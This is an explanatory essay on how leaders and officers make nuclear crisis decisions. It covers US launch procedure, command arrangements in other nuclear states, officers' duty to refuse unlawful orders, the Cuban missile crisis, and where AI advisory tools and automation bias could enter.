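# Human judgement in nuclear crises: leaders, officers and AI advice

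## How a nuclear decision is made and where AI advice can enter

Nuclear crisis management is the effort to protect a state's interests in a confrontation between nuclear-armed states while preventing nuclear war. A president or prime minister leads it with a handful of ministers and advisers and the most senior commanders. Below them are the officers who watch for an attack and the crews who would fire the weapons. Civil-military relations are the ways political leaders and the armed forces share authority, information and responsibility. Computers have helped these people watch for attack since the 1950s. Newer software can also summarise intelligence, predict an opponent's next move or propose a response. The US military already uses such tools in conventional war. Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026) recounts how it used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible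 targets in the 2026 campaign against Iran.

How much a human or AI adviser can contribute depends on how long the leader has to decide. When one nuclear power is losing a conventional war against another, the danger is escalation, a move to more intense or wider conflict. The losing side's leaders may argue for days over whether to use a nuclear weapon, while staff revise assessments, planners prepare strikes and allies call. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) describes a process that can include extensive planning, a higher state of readiness and regular briefings of the president.

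After a warning of incoming missiles, there is no time for most of that. A missile fired from Russia reaches the United States in around 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half as long, according to the Congressional Research Service. A president who wants to use the land-based missiles before the attack destroys them has to give the order while the enemy warheads are still in flight. Firing nuclear weapons after an attack is detected but before it lands is called launch on warning, though officials often prefer the phrase "launch under attack".

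The deadline for a nuclear decision is partly the president's choice. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress ordered, distinguishes cases where a president has hours or a few days to decide from cases where there are only minutes. In either case, it notes, the president may decline to fire and keep gathering information. American submarines at sea would probably survive a first strike and could retaliate later. By waiting, a president mainly risks losing the missiles in their silos and, in the worst case, the ability to send orders to the forces that remain.

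### The American sequence

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, people, procedures and links that warn leaders of attack and carry their orders to nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, sum up the requirement as "always/never", meaning that the weapons must always work when the president orders their use and must never go off by accident or without that order. The president has sole authority, which means he or she may order nuclear use without anyone else's consent.

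Infrared satellites first detect the heat of a rocket within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain later track the missile in the middle of its flight. Operators have to distinguish the launch from aurora, solar glare and interference, then work out from its position and direction whether it threatens anyone. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, examines the rules for this work in a 2011 document from Strategic Command, which runs the US nuclear forces. Newer rules may have replaced it. Its drafters concede that the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated". They also set two different standards for warnings that draw on the same satellites. For short-range missiles aimed at troops in a war zone, speed comes first and commanders accept more false reports. Warning of an attack on the United States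 itself has to be unambiguous, a word that recurs so often in the document that Hayes finds it close to delusional.

Assessing a possible attack takes human judgement as well as sensor data. Staff check the automated displays by speaking to the sensor sites, and they look for two independent sources that work on different physical principles, normally infrared and radar. The commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, then judges whether North America is under attack. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its 2020 handbook, states that the assessment combines sensor information with the commander's view of its validity. These steps take minutes, and radar cannot confirm what the satellites detected until the missile has climbed into the radar's view, so much of the half hour has gone before the president hears anything.

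The assessment reaches the president over an emergency conference call. The defense secretary, senior commanders and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking officer, are meant to join. The secretary advises if asked but, contrary to a common belief, does not confirm the order. The chairman helps authenticate the order and make sure the president understands what it would do. But Blair reports that in exercises and in real incidents, several of which were set off by North Korean launches, the notification often failed to reach key advisers in time. Sometimes none of them joined, leaving the president alone on the line with the head of Strategic Command.

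This officer, currently Admiral Richard Correll, briefs the president on the options and their consequences. A military aide who stays close to the president carries the "football", a satchel containing the war plans and a one-page graphic summary of the main choices. According to the Pentagon, a president in a crisis hears how likely nuclear strikes are to achieve their objectives, and what their diplomatic, strategic, operational and legal implications would be. Blair writes that under high threat the briefing may shrink to 30 seconds, which leaves little time to cover these subjects. Liang (2026), in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*, reports that Correll and another senior official said in August 2026 that a review now under way will recommend additional limited nuclear options.

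The president then chooses, usually from prepared plans, though Strategic Command can draw up a new one if there is enough time. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who estimate that the president would have less than 10 minutes to decide. Blair puts it at six minutes or less, and Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, at "at best 2-3 minutes". Nobody has measured this in a real attack. Lewis starts with the missile's flight time and subtracts the time needed for detection, assessment and launch, so such estimates depend on how long each step is assumed to take. If a missile arrives in 15 minutes, the same calculation may leave no time to decide.

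Analysts disagree about how much pressure a president faces in those minutes to authorise retaliation at once. Blair, a former missile launch officer, uses the military's word "jamming" for this pressure and says that exercises still rehearse it. Defenders of the present arrangement reply that a president always has options to delay and would be unlikely to read an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, notes that US policy allows a president to "ride out" an attack and respond afterwards. These claims are compatible, because a president can be free to wait even if everyone else on the call has practised responding at once.

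The remaining steps are quick. Officers in the Pentagon's command centre have been listening and have already started to prepare the order. One of them reads out a challenge, and within seconds the president answers with the matching code from a card known as the "biscuit". The challenge is usually two letters in the phonetic alphabet, according to Business Insider's *Here's how easy it is for the US president to launch*. Formatting and sending the order takes a couple of minutes. The message is shorter than a tweet and contains the war plan, the time to begin, a code to unlock the weapons, and another code that the crews compare with one in their safes.

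Crews check that the order is authentic but do not review the reasons for it. In the missile fields, five crews in separate places control each group of 50 missiles and "vote" for the launch. Each crew needs little more than a minute for its checklist, and as many as 400 missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the president's order. On a submarine, the captain, the executive officer and two others authenticate the message, and the first missiles could launch after about 15 minutes. Bombers on full alert would need about eight hours to reach their launch points. Strategic Command could try to send a termination order, but Blair judges that it would almost certainly come too late to stop the missiles.

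### Where AI tools could enter

A decision-support tool is software that gathers or summarises information, makes forecasts or recommends actions, while a person makes the decision. Nuclear command has used such tools for decades. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, list algorithms that characterise a threat from raw sensor data, systems that automatically track the readiness of forces, and programs that show leaders their options and the consequences of each. Most of this software follows rules its designers wrote. Newer AI learns patterns from data, which makes it more flexible. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, points out that this also makes its reasoning harder to follow or reproduce. The best-known kind is the language model, which is trained on text and can write reports, answer questions and recommend actions.

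The most obvious use for AI is in processing sensor data. By 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to decide whether it is likely to be a missile, in order to reduce false tracks. AI could also compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier ones, or detect that a sensor is failing. Agahi, who describes these uses, distinguishes detecting a launch from judging a threat. Whether five missiles mean war depends on what the two governments have said and done in the preceding days, which a classifier trained on infrared signatures does not take into account. Data from test launches is plentiful, but Messmer observes that little data from nuclear crises exists, and a system trained on other situations may misread signals in one.

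AI can also influence a nuclear decision through intelligence reports, where its role is less visible. An analyst who has nothing to do with nuclear forces might use a language model to condense a thousand intercepted messages into a page. That page is used in one assessment, which is used in another, and some of it reaches the people preparing nuclear options. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, says he thinks this is a more immediate danger than AI inside the command system, because leaders may not know that a model shaped what they are reading. He wants staffs to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

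Planners could use AI to draft strike options. Saltini and colleagues expect tools that continuously generate, evaluate and reprioritise these options as new intelligence arrives, whereas older planning relied on fixed flight profiles and predetermined logistics. AI could influence a decision even when a president has only six minutes and will not consult it, because the plans in the satchel took months to prepare and software may have helped decide which ones to include.

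Even earlier in the process, AI could help forecast an adversary's actions. Command centres already have simulation tools for "what if" questions, and AI could extend these to estimate how an opponent will respond to a given move. It could also watch for signs that an opponent is preparing an attack. Chambers and colleagues do not discuss AI here, but they recommend better warning of this kind because it lets staff develop options before the decision period begins. They also caution that extra time does not fix other causes of miscalculation, such as bad assumptions, groupthink and too much information. This caution applies to any tool promoted for its speed.

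Finally, an AI tool could recommend an action. Saltini and colleagues expect AI systems to suggest courses of action and contingency plans "within moments", leaving the final decision to human commanders. A recommendation differs from a forecast and the other kinds of help because the person who receives it can simply agree instead of working out what to do.

Sources disagree about whether AI is already being integrated into nuclear command. Saltini and colleagues thought in July 2025 that integration was "highly likely" to be under way. Two months later, Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into nuclear command systems or its formal decision procedures. Some of the evidence for integration is weak, because agreements between AI companies and the US nuclear laboratories concern research and risk testing and have little to do with command.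 But General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, had told Congress in March 2025 that his command would use AI to speed up decision-making. Shanahan himself quotes this testimony, so his claim looks too strong. Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has since announced technology to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. For the modernisation as a whole, Dumbacher's account is probably the most accurate, in which most upgrades replace analogue equipment with digital, and the likely exceptions are planning, the integration of intelligence, and early warning. Many of the systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so the line between nuclear and conventional uses of AI is unclear.

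All of these uses are advice. Advising changes what a person believes or which choices they consider, deciding commits the state to one of those choices, and executing carries out that commitment. Software has long had a part in execution, since pre-programmed systems compose the coded launch message once the president has chosen. Human control, often called keeping a "human in the loop", is the commitment that people, not machines, decide on nuclear use. The US government repeated that commitment in May 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Engaging the Younger Generations*. A tool that only advises is consistent with it, but could still settle the outcome if everyone on the call defers to the tool. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the underlying tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine does not flag. Shanahan expects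 this bias to be worst under time pressure, ambiguity and extreme stress, and the conference call involves all three.

No government has disclosed a nuclear crisis in which leaders took advice from a modern AI system, so the evidence on what such advice would do is indirect. It consists of laws and command rules, records of past crises and false alarms, war games (structured exercises in which people or AI models play the sides in an invented conflict), theory, experiments on people, tests of language models, and reports of AI tools in ordinary military use. Each kind of evidence has gaps. Records of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 show how leaders made decisions without language models. Players in some war games can consult these models, but they know that nobody will die, and it is hard to say how strongly they are still influenced by the nuclear taboo, the widely shared norm that nuclear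 weapons should not be used.

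## Who may order, advise and refuse under law and military rules

Laws, doctrine, testimony and training rules are evidence of how a nuclear command system is supposed to work. They are fairly clear about who may give the order but much vaguer about who may question or stop it.

The legal basis for the American president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike is not fully settled. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces it largely to policy tradition. In 1948 the National Security Council adopted a paper that left the decision to "the Chief Executive when he considers such decision to be required". The Congressional Research Service instead says the authority is inherent in the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. The difference matters for reform because a president can change a tradition by signing a new policy, but if the power is constitutional,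 courts might strike down a law requiring a second official's consent.

The rule was meant to restrain the armed forces. President Harry Truman did not regard the bomb as an ordinary military weapon and wanted civilians to control it. Dumbacher notes that past reforms likewise aimed to stop rogue commanders and mistakes in silos or on submarines. Today's proposals mostly concern an unwise first strike ordered by the president.

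### Control of the weapons and control of the advice

The political scientist Peter Feaver called the always/never requirement a dilemma, because steps that serve one aim tend to harm the other. President Eisenhower, for example, authorised some senior commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from Washington. This made it harder for an enemy to disarm the country by killing its leaders, but it also meant that more people could fire in confusion. Permissive action links, coded locks that block detonation until someone enters the right number, have the opposite drawback, since a crew that never receives the code cannot use its weapon. *Understanding Cyber Conflict* describes a third demand, that civilians control nuclear weapons far more tightly than conventional ones, which makes the problem a "trilemma".

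Feaver also distinguished two ways of dealing with it. Under assertive control, civilians hold something needed to fire the weapons, such as the codes or the warheads themselves, so officers cannot act alone. Under delegative control, officers hold weapons that are ready to use, and civilians rely on their obedience. According to War on the Rocks, states move "back and forth between delegative and assertive postures" as their sense of urgency, domestic politics and civil-military relations change. States may also switch within a single crisis, a point that the Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3* makes about smaller nuclear powers. The paper adds that outsiders often simply infer a state's command arrangements from its nuclear strategy. A description of those arrangements that is accurate in peacetime could therefore be wrong a few days into a confrontation.

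In the United States, only the president may decide to use nuclear weapons, but military officers hold the codes that unlock them. The card the president carries only confirms the president's identity.

Civilian control requires more than holding the codes, because a leader who depends entirely on officers to explain the options may have little real choice. Samuel Huntington, in *The Soldier and the State* (1957), argued that politicians should set the aims of a war, while officers should have professional autonomy over military means and in return stay out of politics. Eliot Cohen's *Supreme Command* (2002) disputes this. Cohen studied Lincoln, Clemenceau, Churchill and Ben-Gurion, and found that all four questioned their generals closely about operations. He called the relationship an "unequal dialogue", in which both sides speak bluntly and at length but the civilian has the final word.

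Huntington's model protects military expertise from interference by amateurs, and Cohen's evidence, which comes from four exceptional leaders, gives little reason to expect an average politician to question generals well. But officers' autonomy is hard to defend for nuclear weapons, because hardly any choice of target is purely military. CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* identifies the concessions that presidents might make to military expertise as the weakness of the American system. *Principals with Agency* (2022) distinguishes civilians who choose to defer to officers from those who defer out of ignorance or lack of power, and argues that control means little unless civilians "exercise choice independently on a routine basis". A president with six minutes to decide has no time for the dialogue Cohen describes, so it would have to take place months earlier, while planners are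 writing the options.

### How the nuclear-armed states differ

Russia's published doctrine, revised in November 2024, reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president. Three briefcases known as Cheget connect the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff to the command system, and public accounts differ on whether the president's alone is enough to authorise a launch. The General Staff sends the launch orders, so the president needs at least its cooperation. Russia is thought to keep most of its shorter-range warheads in central storage, away from the units that would fire them, a strongly assertive arrangement. Perimeter, a Soviet-era backup, is closer to delegation. Former Soviet officers have described a small crew in a deep bunker who could release the missiles if nuclear explosions had cut off the leadership.

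In Britain only the prime minister may authorise nuclear use, but the missile submarines have no lock that needs a code from London. The safeguard on board is that several people must act together. Each new prime minister handwrites a letter to the commander of each of the four submarines, who would open it only if an attack had destroyed the government. The letter may reportedly tell the commander to retaliate, hold fire, use their own judgement or join an ally's forces. While the government still exists, the order passes through the chief of the defence staff, the head of the armed forces. Charles Guthrie, a former chief, told the BBC in 2008 that a chief who thought the prime minister had gone mad would make sure nobody obeyed, though this was his expectation rather than a published rule.

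India has tried harder than most nuclear states to keep its weapons out of military custody. Only the Political Council of its Nuclear Command Authority, which the prime minister chairs, may authorise nuclear use, under arrangements the government summarised in January 2003. An Executive Council under the national security adviser gives advice, and a military command carries out the decision. For years civilian scientists reportedly kept warheads or their cores apart from the missiles, so officers could not have launched a nuclear strike on their own. This separation does not work for a submarine on patrol or for missiles sealed in canisters with their warheads attached, so it has probably weakened as India has acquired both.

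The remaining states disclose less. In France, only the president may order a nuclear strike. China's forces answer to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, and it is unclear whether he needs the other members' agreement. A 2022 North Korean law gives Kim Jong Un all decisive power over nuclear weapons, but also provides for an automatic strike if an attack endangers the command system. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons and publishes no rules for them.

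### Pakistan's change of November 2025

Pakistan also has a council on paper, the National Command Authority, founded in 2000, which includes ministers and military chiefs under the prime minister. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *National Command Authority (NCA)* cites a judgement by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute, that "the military would probably prevail" in practice despite this civilian appearance.

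The 27th amendment to the constitution, published in the Gazette of Pakistan as the *Twenty-seventh Amendment Act, 2025* (2025), brought the formal rules closer to that practice. It abolished the post of chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee, whose holder had managed nuclear matters across the three services, and made the army chief also Chief of Defence Forces. It also created the post of Commander of the National Strategic Command, which the prime minister fills from the army on the army chief's recommendation. The army chief, Asim Munir, is a field marshal. Under the amendment, a field marshal stays in uniform for life and can be removed only by the procedure for removing a president.

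The strategic commander brings together forces that each service had run separately since 2000 and reports directly to the army chief, according to an analysis in South Asian Voices. General Aamer Raza became the first commander on 24 July 2026 (Aaj News, *President confers Nishan-e-Imtiaz on Commander NSC Gen Raza*). The National Command Authority keeps the final say over nuclear policy and use, according to Dawn's *President approves Nishan-i-Imtiaz for new strategic command chief* (2026).

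Parliament then changed the authority itself. Both houses passed two bills on 20 August 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *Parliament passes Defence Forces Act* (2026). The National Assembly of Pakistan's *National Command Authority (Amendment) Act, 2026* (2026) gives the army chief the seat of the chairman, whose post was abolished. It also adds the strategic commander as a member and backdates both changes to November 2025. Because the act removes one existing entry, the number of officers on the council seems to stay the same, but one of them now nominates another. The Express Tribune also reported that nobody can challenge the strategic commander's appointment in court.

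Supporters argue that a single chain of command reduces the risk that bureaucratic confusion will cause accidental escalation. South Asian Voices makes this case and expects quicker decisions in a war with India, but it also reports the fear that army priorities will crowd out the navy and air force. Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) is mainly concerned with the unprecedented power of one officer, who gains full command over the division that manages the nuclear stockpile. The army chief also oversees a new force of conventional long-range missiles. Common command may coordinate the two arsenals better, but it would not help India tell whether an incoming missile is conventional or nuclear.

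Formally, nobody new can order a nuclear strike. The more important change may be to the advice a prime minister hears. The second bill makes the Chief of Defence Forces the prime minister's principal military adviser, according to the Associated Press of Pakistan's *NA passes National Command Authority, Defence Forces of Pakistan bills* (2026). Abbasi adds in *Pakistan parliament approves bill reshaping military command structure* that the chief gains broad powers to discipline and dismiss personnel. A prime minister who wanted a second military opinion would have to ask officers who work under the chief.

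### What an American officer may do with an unlawful order

The fullest public discussion of refusal is in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019), the record of a hearing on 14 November 2017. President Trump had threatened North Korea with "fire and fury" that August, and some senators said they feared an impulsive strike. The witnesses were Feaver; Robert Kehler, a retired general who had led Strategic Command; and Brian McKeon, a former acting under secretary of defense.

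Kehler held that the military must obey a lawful order from the proper authority and refuse an unlawful one. Nuclear orders have to meet the same tests as any others. The attack must serve a genuine military purpose (necessity), aim at military targets and not civilians (distinction), and not cause civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain (proportionality). When Senator Ben Cardin asked Kehler whether he would have disobeyed a president who ordered a first strike that failed the proportionality test, Kehler said yes.

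Faced with a doubtful order, Kehler would have said that he had a question and was not ready to proceed. When Senator Ron Johnson asked what would happen then, Kehler said he did not know exactly. McKeon supposed that the president would tell the defense secretary to order the commander to act. If the commander still resisted, McKeon said, the president could replace the secretary or the commander, but this would cause "a real constitutional crisis".

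The witnesses also could not say how clearly unlawful an order must be before an officer may refuse it. Senator Todd Young asked whether the test was that no reasonable person could find the strike proportionate. McKeon knew of no strict standard, and Kehler could not describe one. American military law generally favours obedience. The *Manual for Courts-Martial* lets a court infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful unless it is patently illegal, so an officer who refuses an order risks a court later finding that it was lawful.

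Lawyers do most of their work before a crisis. Kehler said they take part in every step of planning, so any option in the prepared "playbook" has already passed legal review. He said planners apply the same standards, but faster, to a plan drawn up during a crisis. This makes a refusal under missile attack unlikely, because the officer would have to argue that a pre-approved plan had become illegal in the circumstances. If software helps draft the options, reviewers therefore have to find its mistakes during planning.

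Feaver expected the system to carry out whatever the president decided if the military woke the president because an attack was under way. If an angry president who wanted something done woke the military, he thought many people would have to cooperate, and their questions would slow things down. That delay is plausible but depends on the procedure. If, as Blair describes, officers in the Pentagon are already preparing the message during the call, an objection from the head of Strategic Command works only if those officers choose to wait for the argument to finish.

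McKeon offered a different ground for refusal. He argued that the constitution lets a president respond to an attack or pre-empt an imminent one, but that starting a war with a nuclear-armed state needs a vote of Congress. He would consider an attack imminent if missiles were on launchpads and good intelligence showed they were about to be fired at the United States, but not merely because North Korea had a bomb. If officers accepted this reading, a surprise first strike without a vote would be unlawful even if planners had chosen the targets carefully. But presidents of both parties have claimed wider powers, and Kehler thought Congress should settle the limits of presidential authority and then tell the military.

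Senator Marco Rubio objected that the country could not have "bunker lawyers" up and down the chain disobeying orders they disliked, and said that allies and enemies were listening. McKeon partly agreed. He said the system is meant to leave the decision to the secretary and the four-star officers, not to a 23-year-old lieutenant in a launch centre. All three witnesses were wary of requiring a second signature, such as the vice president's, because it would raise constitutional questions and might weaken deterrence.

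An order can also be lawful but reckless, in which case an officer may advise against it but not refuse it. This distinction became pressing again during the war with Iran. In *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, Slovic and McDermott (2026) argue that Trump shows many of the psychological characteristics that may lead to unwise nuclear use. In their title, they call on senior officials to deny him that choice. Under the rules described at the hearing, however, those officials have a duty to refuse only if the order is illegal.

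### Two attempts to add a check

In August 1974, as the Watergate scandal was ending Richard Nixon's presidency, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told military commanders to check any unusual order from the White House, including a nuclear one, with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before acting. Aides had described Nixon as distraught and drinking heavily. The account of Schlesinger's instruction relies on press reports and later recollections, and no written version has been found. Asking commanders to check an order is milder than telling them to refuse it, and Schlesinger had some standing to ask because the defense secretary is normally in the chain of command.

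The case against him is that he had no power to attach a condition to the president's authority. Under the present statute, the chain of command runs from the president through the secretary to the commanders "unless otherwise directed by the President", so a president may bypass the secretary. Kissinger had no place in the chain. A secret check is also hard to limit, because a secretary with worse motives could use the same instruction to block a president who was well.

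General Mark Milley's actions in January 2021, when he was chairman of the Joint Chiefs, are better documented. On 8 January, two days after a crowd stormed the Capitol, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi phoned him to ask what would prevent an unstable president from ordering a launch. In *Peril* (2021), the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa report that Milley then gathered senior officers from the Pentagon's command centre, went through the launch procedure, told them he was part of it whatever anyone else said, and had each confirm this aloud. In September 2021, Milley told the Senate that he had held the meeting to refresh everyone's memory of the procedures and had not tried to insert himself into the chain of command.

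The defence of Milley is that he asked for nothing new, since the chairman is supposed to be on the conference call. In a memo to Congress cited by the Congressional Research Service, he described himself as part of the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command. His critics think the meeting blurred that line. If the officers understood that they should not act until Milley was on the phone, he could veto a launch by staying off the call, although McKeon had told the Senate four years earlier that the chairman is not in the chain of command. Reminding officers to follow a procedure that includes him would change nothing, but telling them to do nothing without him would change who can launch. In Woodward and Costa's account, his words are closer to a reminder, but a colonel who had just had to say yes out loud could have heard them as an order to wait for him.

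Schlesinger had the better legal position, but Milley had the better factual case because he could point to an existing procedure. Neither check was tested, because no order came.

### Screening and training

The Pentagon screens the people who handle nuclear weapons but not the president who may order their use. Its Personnel Reliability Program checks their medical and psychological history, drug and alcohol use, finances and conduct. A commander certifies each person and can suspend the certification at any time. A two-person rule keeps anyone from being alone with a weapon or its controls. New missile officers train for several months in California before qualifying at their base. They then take regular written tests and practise launches in a simulator.

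This training rewards speed and accuracy and leaves judgement about the war to others. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him, on the grounds that a launch officer did not need to know. This was harsh, but it followed from the system's design. If each crew decided for itself whether the president was sane, the force would not "always" fire, and crews have no information with which to decide.

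Senior officers have more experience. McKeon said that those advising on an order would have 30 to 40 years of service. The defense secretary interviews candidates to lead Strategic Command, the Senate confirms the nominee, and Kehler had already held another four-star post. Everyone in uniform studies the law of armed conflict, but Young also wanted "discernment training", war games in which officers practise deciding whether a particular order is lawful. Kehler replied by describing the general instruction. On the public record, officers practise carrying out orders far more than questioning them, though classified courses may go further.

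The president does not have to take a course, pass a test or undergo screening. An incoming president gets a briefing on the codes and the satchel, and can then choose whether to study the plans or join an exercise. A British prime minister also gets a briefing, and has to write the four letters, which forces at least some thought about retaliation. One argument for demanding so little is democratic. Feaver told the senators that voters chose the president to make this decision, and any board that could fail a president on a nuclear test would have power over the elected government. The person with the most authority on the conference call is therefore the least practised, and the most likely to need quick advice, from a person or a machine.

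### Rules and behaviour

Feaver testified that in a command system, hardware such as coded locks matters less than "software", by which he meant rules and procedures, and that software matters less than "wetware", the people who apply them. He said engineers could have removed people from the launch sequence decades ago, but every generation of leaders has thought this foolhardy because people can catch errors as well as make them.

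Subordinates can also get round rules. Feaver describes a "paradox of control", in which tighter restrictions from above encourage subordinates to invent workarounds that their superiors do not know about or fully understand. For example, the missile force had excellent test results on paper, but in 2014 the Air Force found that dozens of launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated, or known of cheating, on their proficiency tests. The pass mark was 90 per cent, but officers believed their careers depended on perfect scores. Kehler told the Senate that some of the lapses of those years had been blamed on mixed signals about whether the nuclear mission still mattered.

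Written rules are even less informative about advice. They can require a lawyer on the conference call, and in Kehler's experience military lawyers readily raise objections. But that experience came from planning, exercises and conventional operations, and nobody has had to interrupt a president during a nuclear attack. Milley's meeting on 8 January 2021 left the written launch procedure unchanged, but it may have changed how long a duty officer would have waited for the chairman to answer the phone.

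## What records of real crises show about leaders and officers

Rules establish who should decide in a crisis, but not how those people will think and argue. The fullest evidence comes from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, because President John Kennedy secretly taped many of his meetings. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba that could reach much of the United States. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the sites on 14 October, and Kennedy saw the pictures two days later. He spent most of a week choosing a response in secret with a group of advisers later called the ExComm.

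### From an air strike to a blockade

Kennedy first wanted to bomb. By the end of the first meeting, on 16 October, he had said that the United States would certainly take out the missiles. He left open whether to hit airfields as well, and whether to invade. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted a larger attack. Notes cited in University of Virginia Press' *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962* record that they would rather do nothing than bomb only the medium-range missiles. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara joined them that afternoon, and according to the JFK Library they agreed that a strike should cover all significant military targets in Cuba. But McNamara then spent 40 minutes with his deputy outlining three alternatives, including a blockade, which he presented that evening.

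Time helped the blockade's supporters. Kennedy said on television that December that he would probably not have chosen as prudently if he had had to act in the first 24 hours. He had the time only because the Soviets did not know that the Americans had found the missiles and no newspaper had printed the story. But Soviet crews kept working during the delay, and by 19 October American analysts judged that two sites were already operational.

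That morning Kennedy met the Joint Chiefs for 45 minutes. *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001) contains a nearly complete transcript. The Chiefs had agreed beforehand to recommend a massive air strike without warning. Their chairman, General Maxwell Taylor, conceded that they could never be sure of destroying every missile and that the attack would damage America's alliances.

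Kennedy replied by describing the crisis from Khrushchev's side. He said that if the United States attacked Cuba, the Soviets would have an excuse to seize West Berlin, which Western troops could not hold with conventional forces. Kennedy's only option would then be to fire nuclear weapons, "a hell of an alternative", and the allies would blame him for losing Berlin over an island they thought Americans were obsessed with. He said the Soviets could not ignore an attack that killed many Russians, just as he could not ignore the missiles.

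General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief, disagreed. He expected no reprisal if Kennedy made clear that the United States would fight for Berlin, and said that the Soviets had backed down before when Americans stood firm. He argued that a blockade would give them time to hide the missiles and would lead "right into war", and called it almost as bad as the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. David Shoup, the Marine commandant, asked why missiles in Cuba justified an attack when Americans had lived for months with Soviet missiles aimed at them from Russia. Kennedy agreed that the missiles in Cuba added to the danger but did not create it.

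Some of the officers' military advice was wrong. LeMay warned that the mobile missiles would disappear into the woods, but Naftali and Zelikow note that they were far too large for that, though officials took several more days to realise it. LeMay also thought the Air Force could "guarantee hitting them". Two days later, the general who would have led the strike told Kennedy that he could promise to hit at most 90 per cent of the known missiles.

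Kennedy's understanding of the Soviets was incomplete too. He told the Chiefs there was no doubt that Berlin was what was "basic to them". Soviet sources available since the Cold War suggest that Khrushchev also sent the missiles to protect Cuba from invasion, and an American promise not to invade became part of the settlement. Kennedy's partial understanding was still useful, because he was probably right that an attack would force Khrushchev to respond.

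Historians disagree about whether Kennedy was listening to the Chiefs. History News Network's *Capturing History as it Really Happened in October 1962 (Part 4)* argues that he met them to reveal his decision, not to consult them. Kennedy already favoured the blockade, but Naftali and Zelikow find that he was less sure of it after the meeting. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, had switched overnight to supporting an air strike, and Kennedy asked him to keep that option open. McNamara also told the Chiefs to plan both courses in detail. The meeting therefore looks more like Cohen's unequal dialogue than an announcement.

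After Kennedy left the room, the tape recorded Shoup complaining, with much swearing, that the president would attack "piecemeal" when he should either do the job properly or leave it alone. The Chiefs had understood that Kennedy was leaning towards a blockade, and they obeyed him anyway. The next day the National Security Council (1962) met for more than two and a half hours, with Taylor representing the Chiefs, and Kennedy chose the blockade. He called it a "quarantine" because a blockade is legally an act of war.

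### Running the quarantine and settling the crisis

Civilians then had to decide how closely to supervise the Navy. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the record, October 24* (1962) notes that McNamara and the Chiefs had carefully selected the first two ships to stop, the *Kimovsk* and the *Poltava*. That evening McNamara went to the Navy's command centre and asked Admiral George Anderson, the naval chief, what would happen if a ship refused to halt. Anderson remembered a milder exchange, but in McNamara's telling, Anderson held up a manual and said that the Navy had known how to run a blockade since the eighteenth century. McNamara said he replied that the blockade was meant to send Khrushchev a message, and that nobody was to fire without his permission.

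Anderson had a reasonable case, since officials in Washington could not see what a destroyer captain saw and their interference might endanger crews. But standard procedure allows a warship to disable a vessel that will not stop, and doing so could have started the war that the quarantine was meant to avoid. Both men were also relying on outdated information. Later research on ship positions found that the *Kimovsk* had turned back the day before and was hundreds of miles away.

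On 27 October a Soviet missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Rudolf Anderson. Four days earlier the ExComm had agreed that the United States would answer such an attack by bombing the missile site responsible. The Chiefs were now urging a general air strike within two days, followed by an invasion. Kennedy put off any retaliation until at least the next day. His advisers mostly assumed that Moscow had decided to escalate. Kennedy did not know that Soviet officers in Cuba had fired without Moscow's approval, but by waiting he avoided acting on a plan based on the assumption that Khrushchev had ordered the attack.

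That morning Khrushchev had publicly demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey in exchange for the missiles in Cuba. Most of the ExComm opposed this because NATO allies would think Washington had betrayed them. Kennedy said repeatedly that most people would consider it a fair trade, and that it would be hard to explain a war fought to avoid it. That evening he took eight advisers into the Oval Office. Secretary of State Dean Rusk suggested that Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, tell the Soviet ambassador privately that the Jupiters would go, provided Moscow never called it a deal. All nine agreed to keep this from the rest of the ExComm. The next day Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw his missiles.

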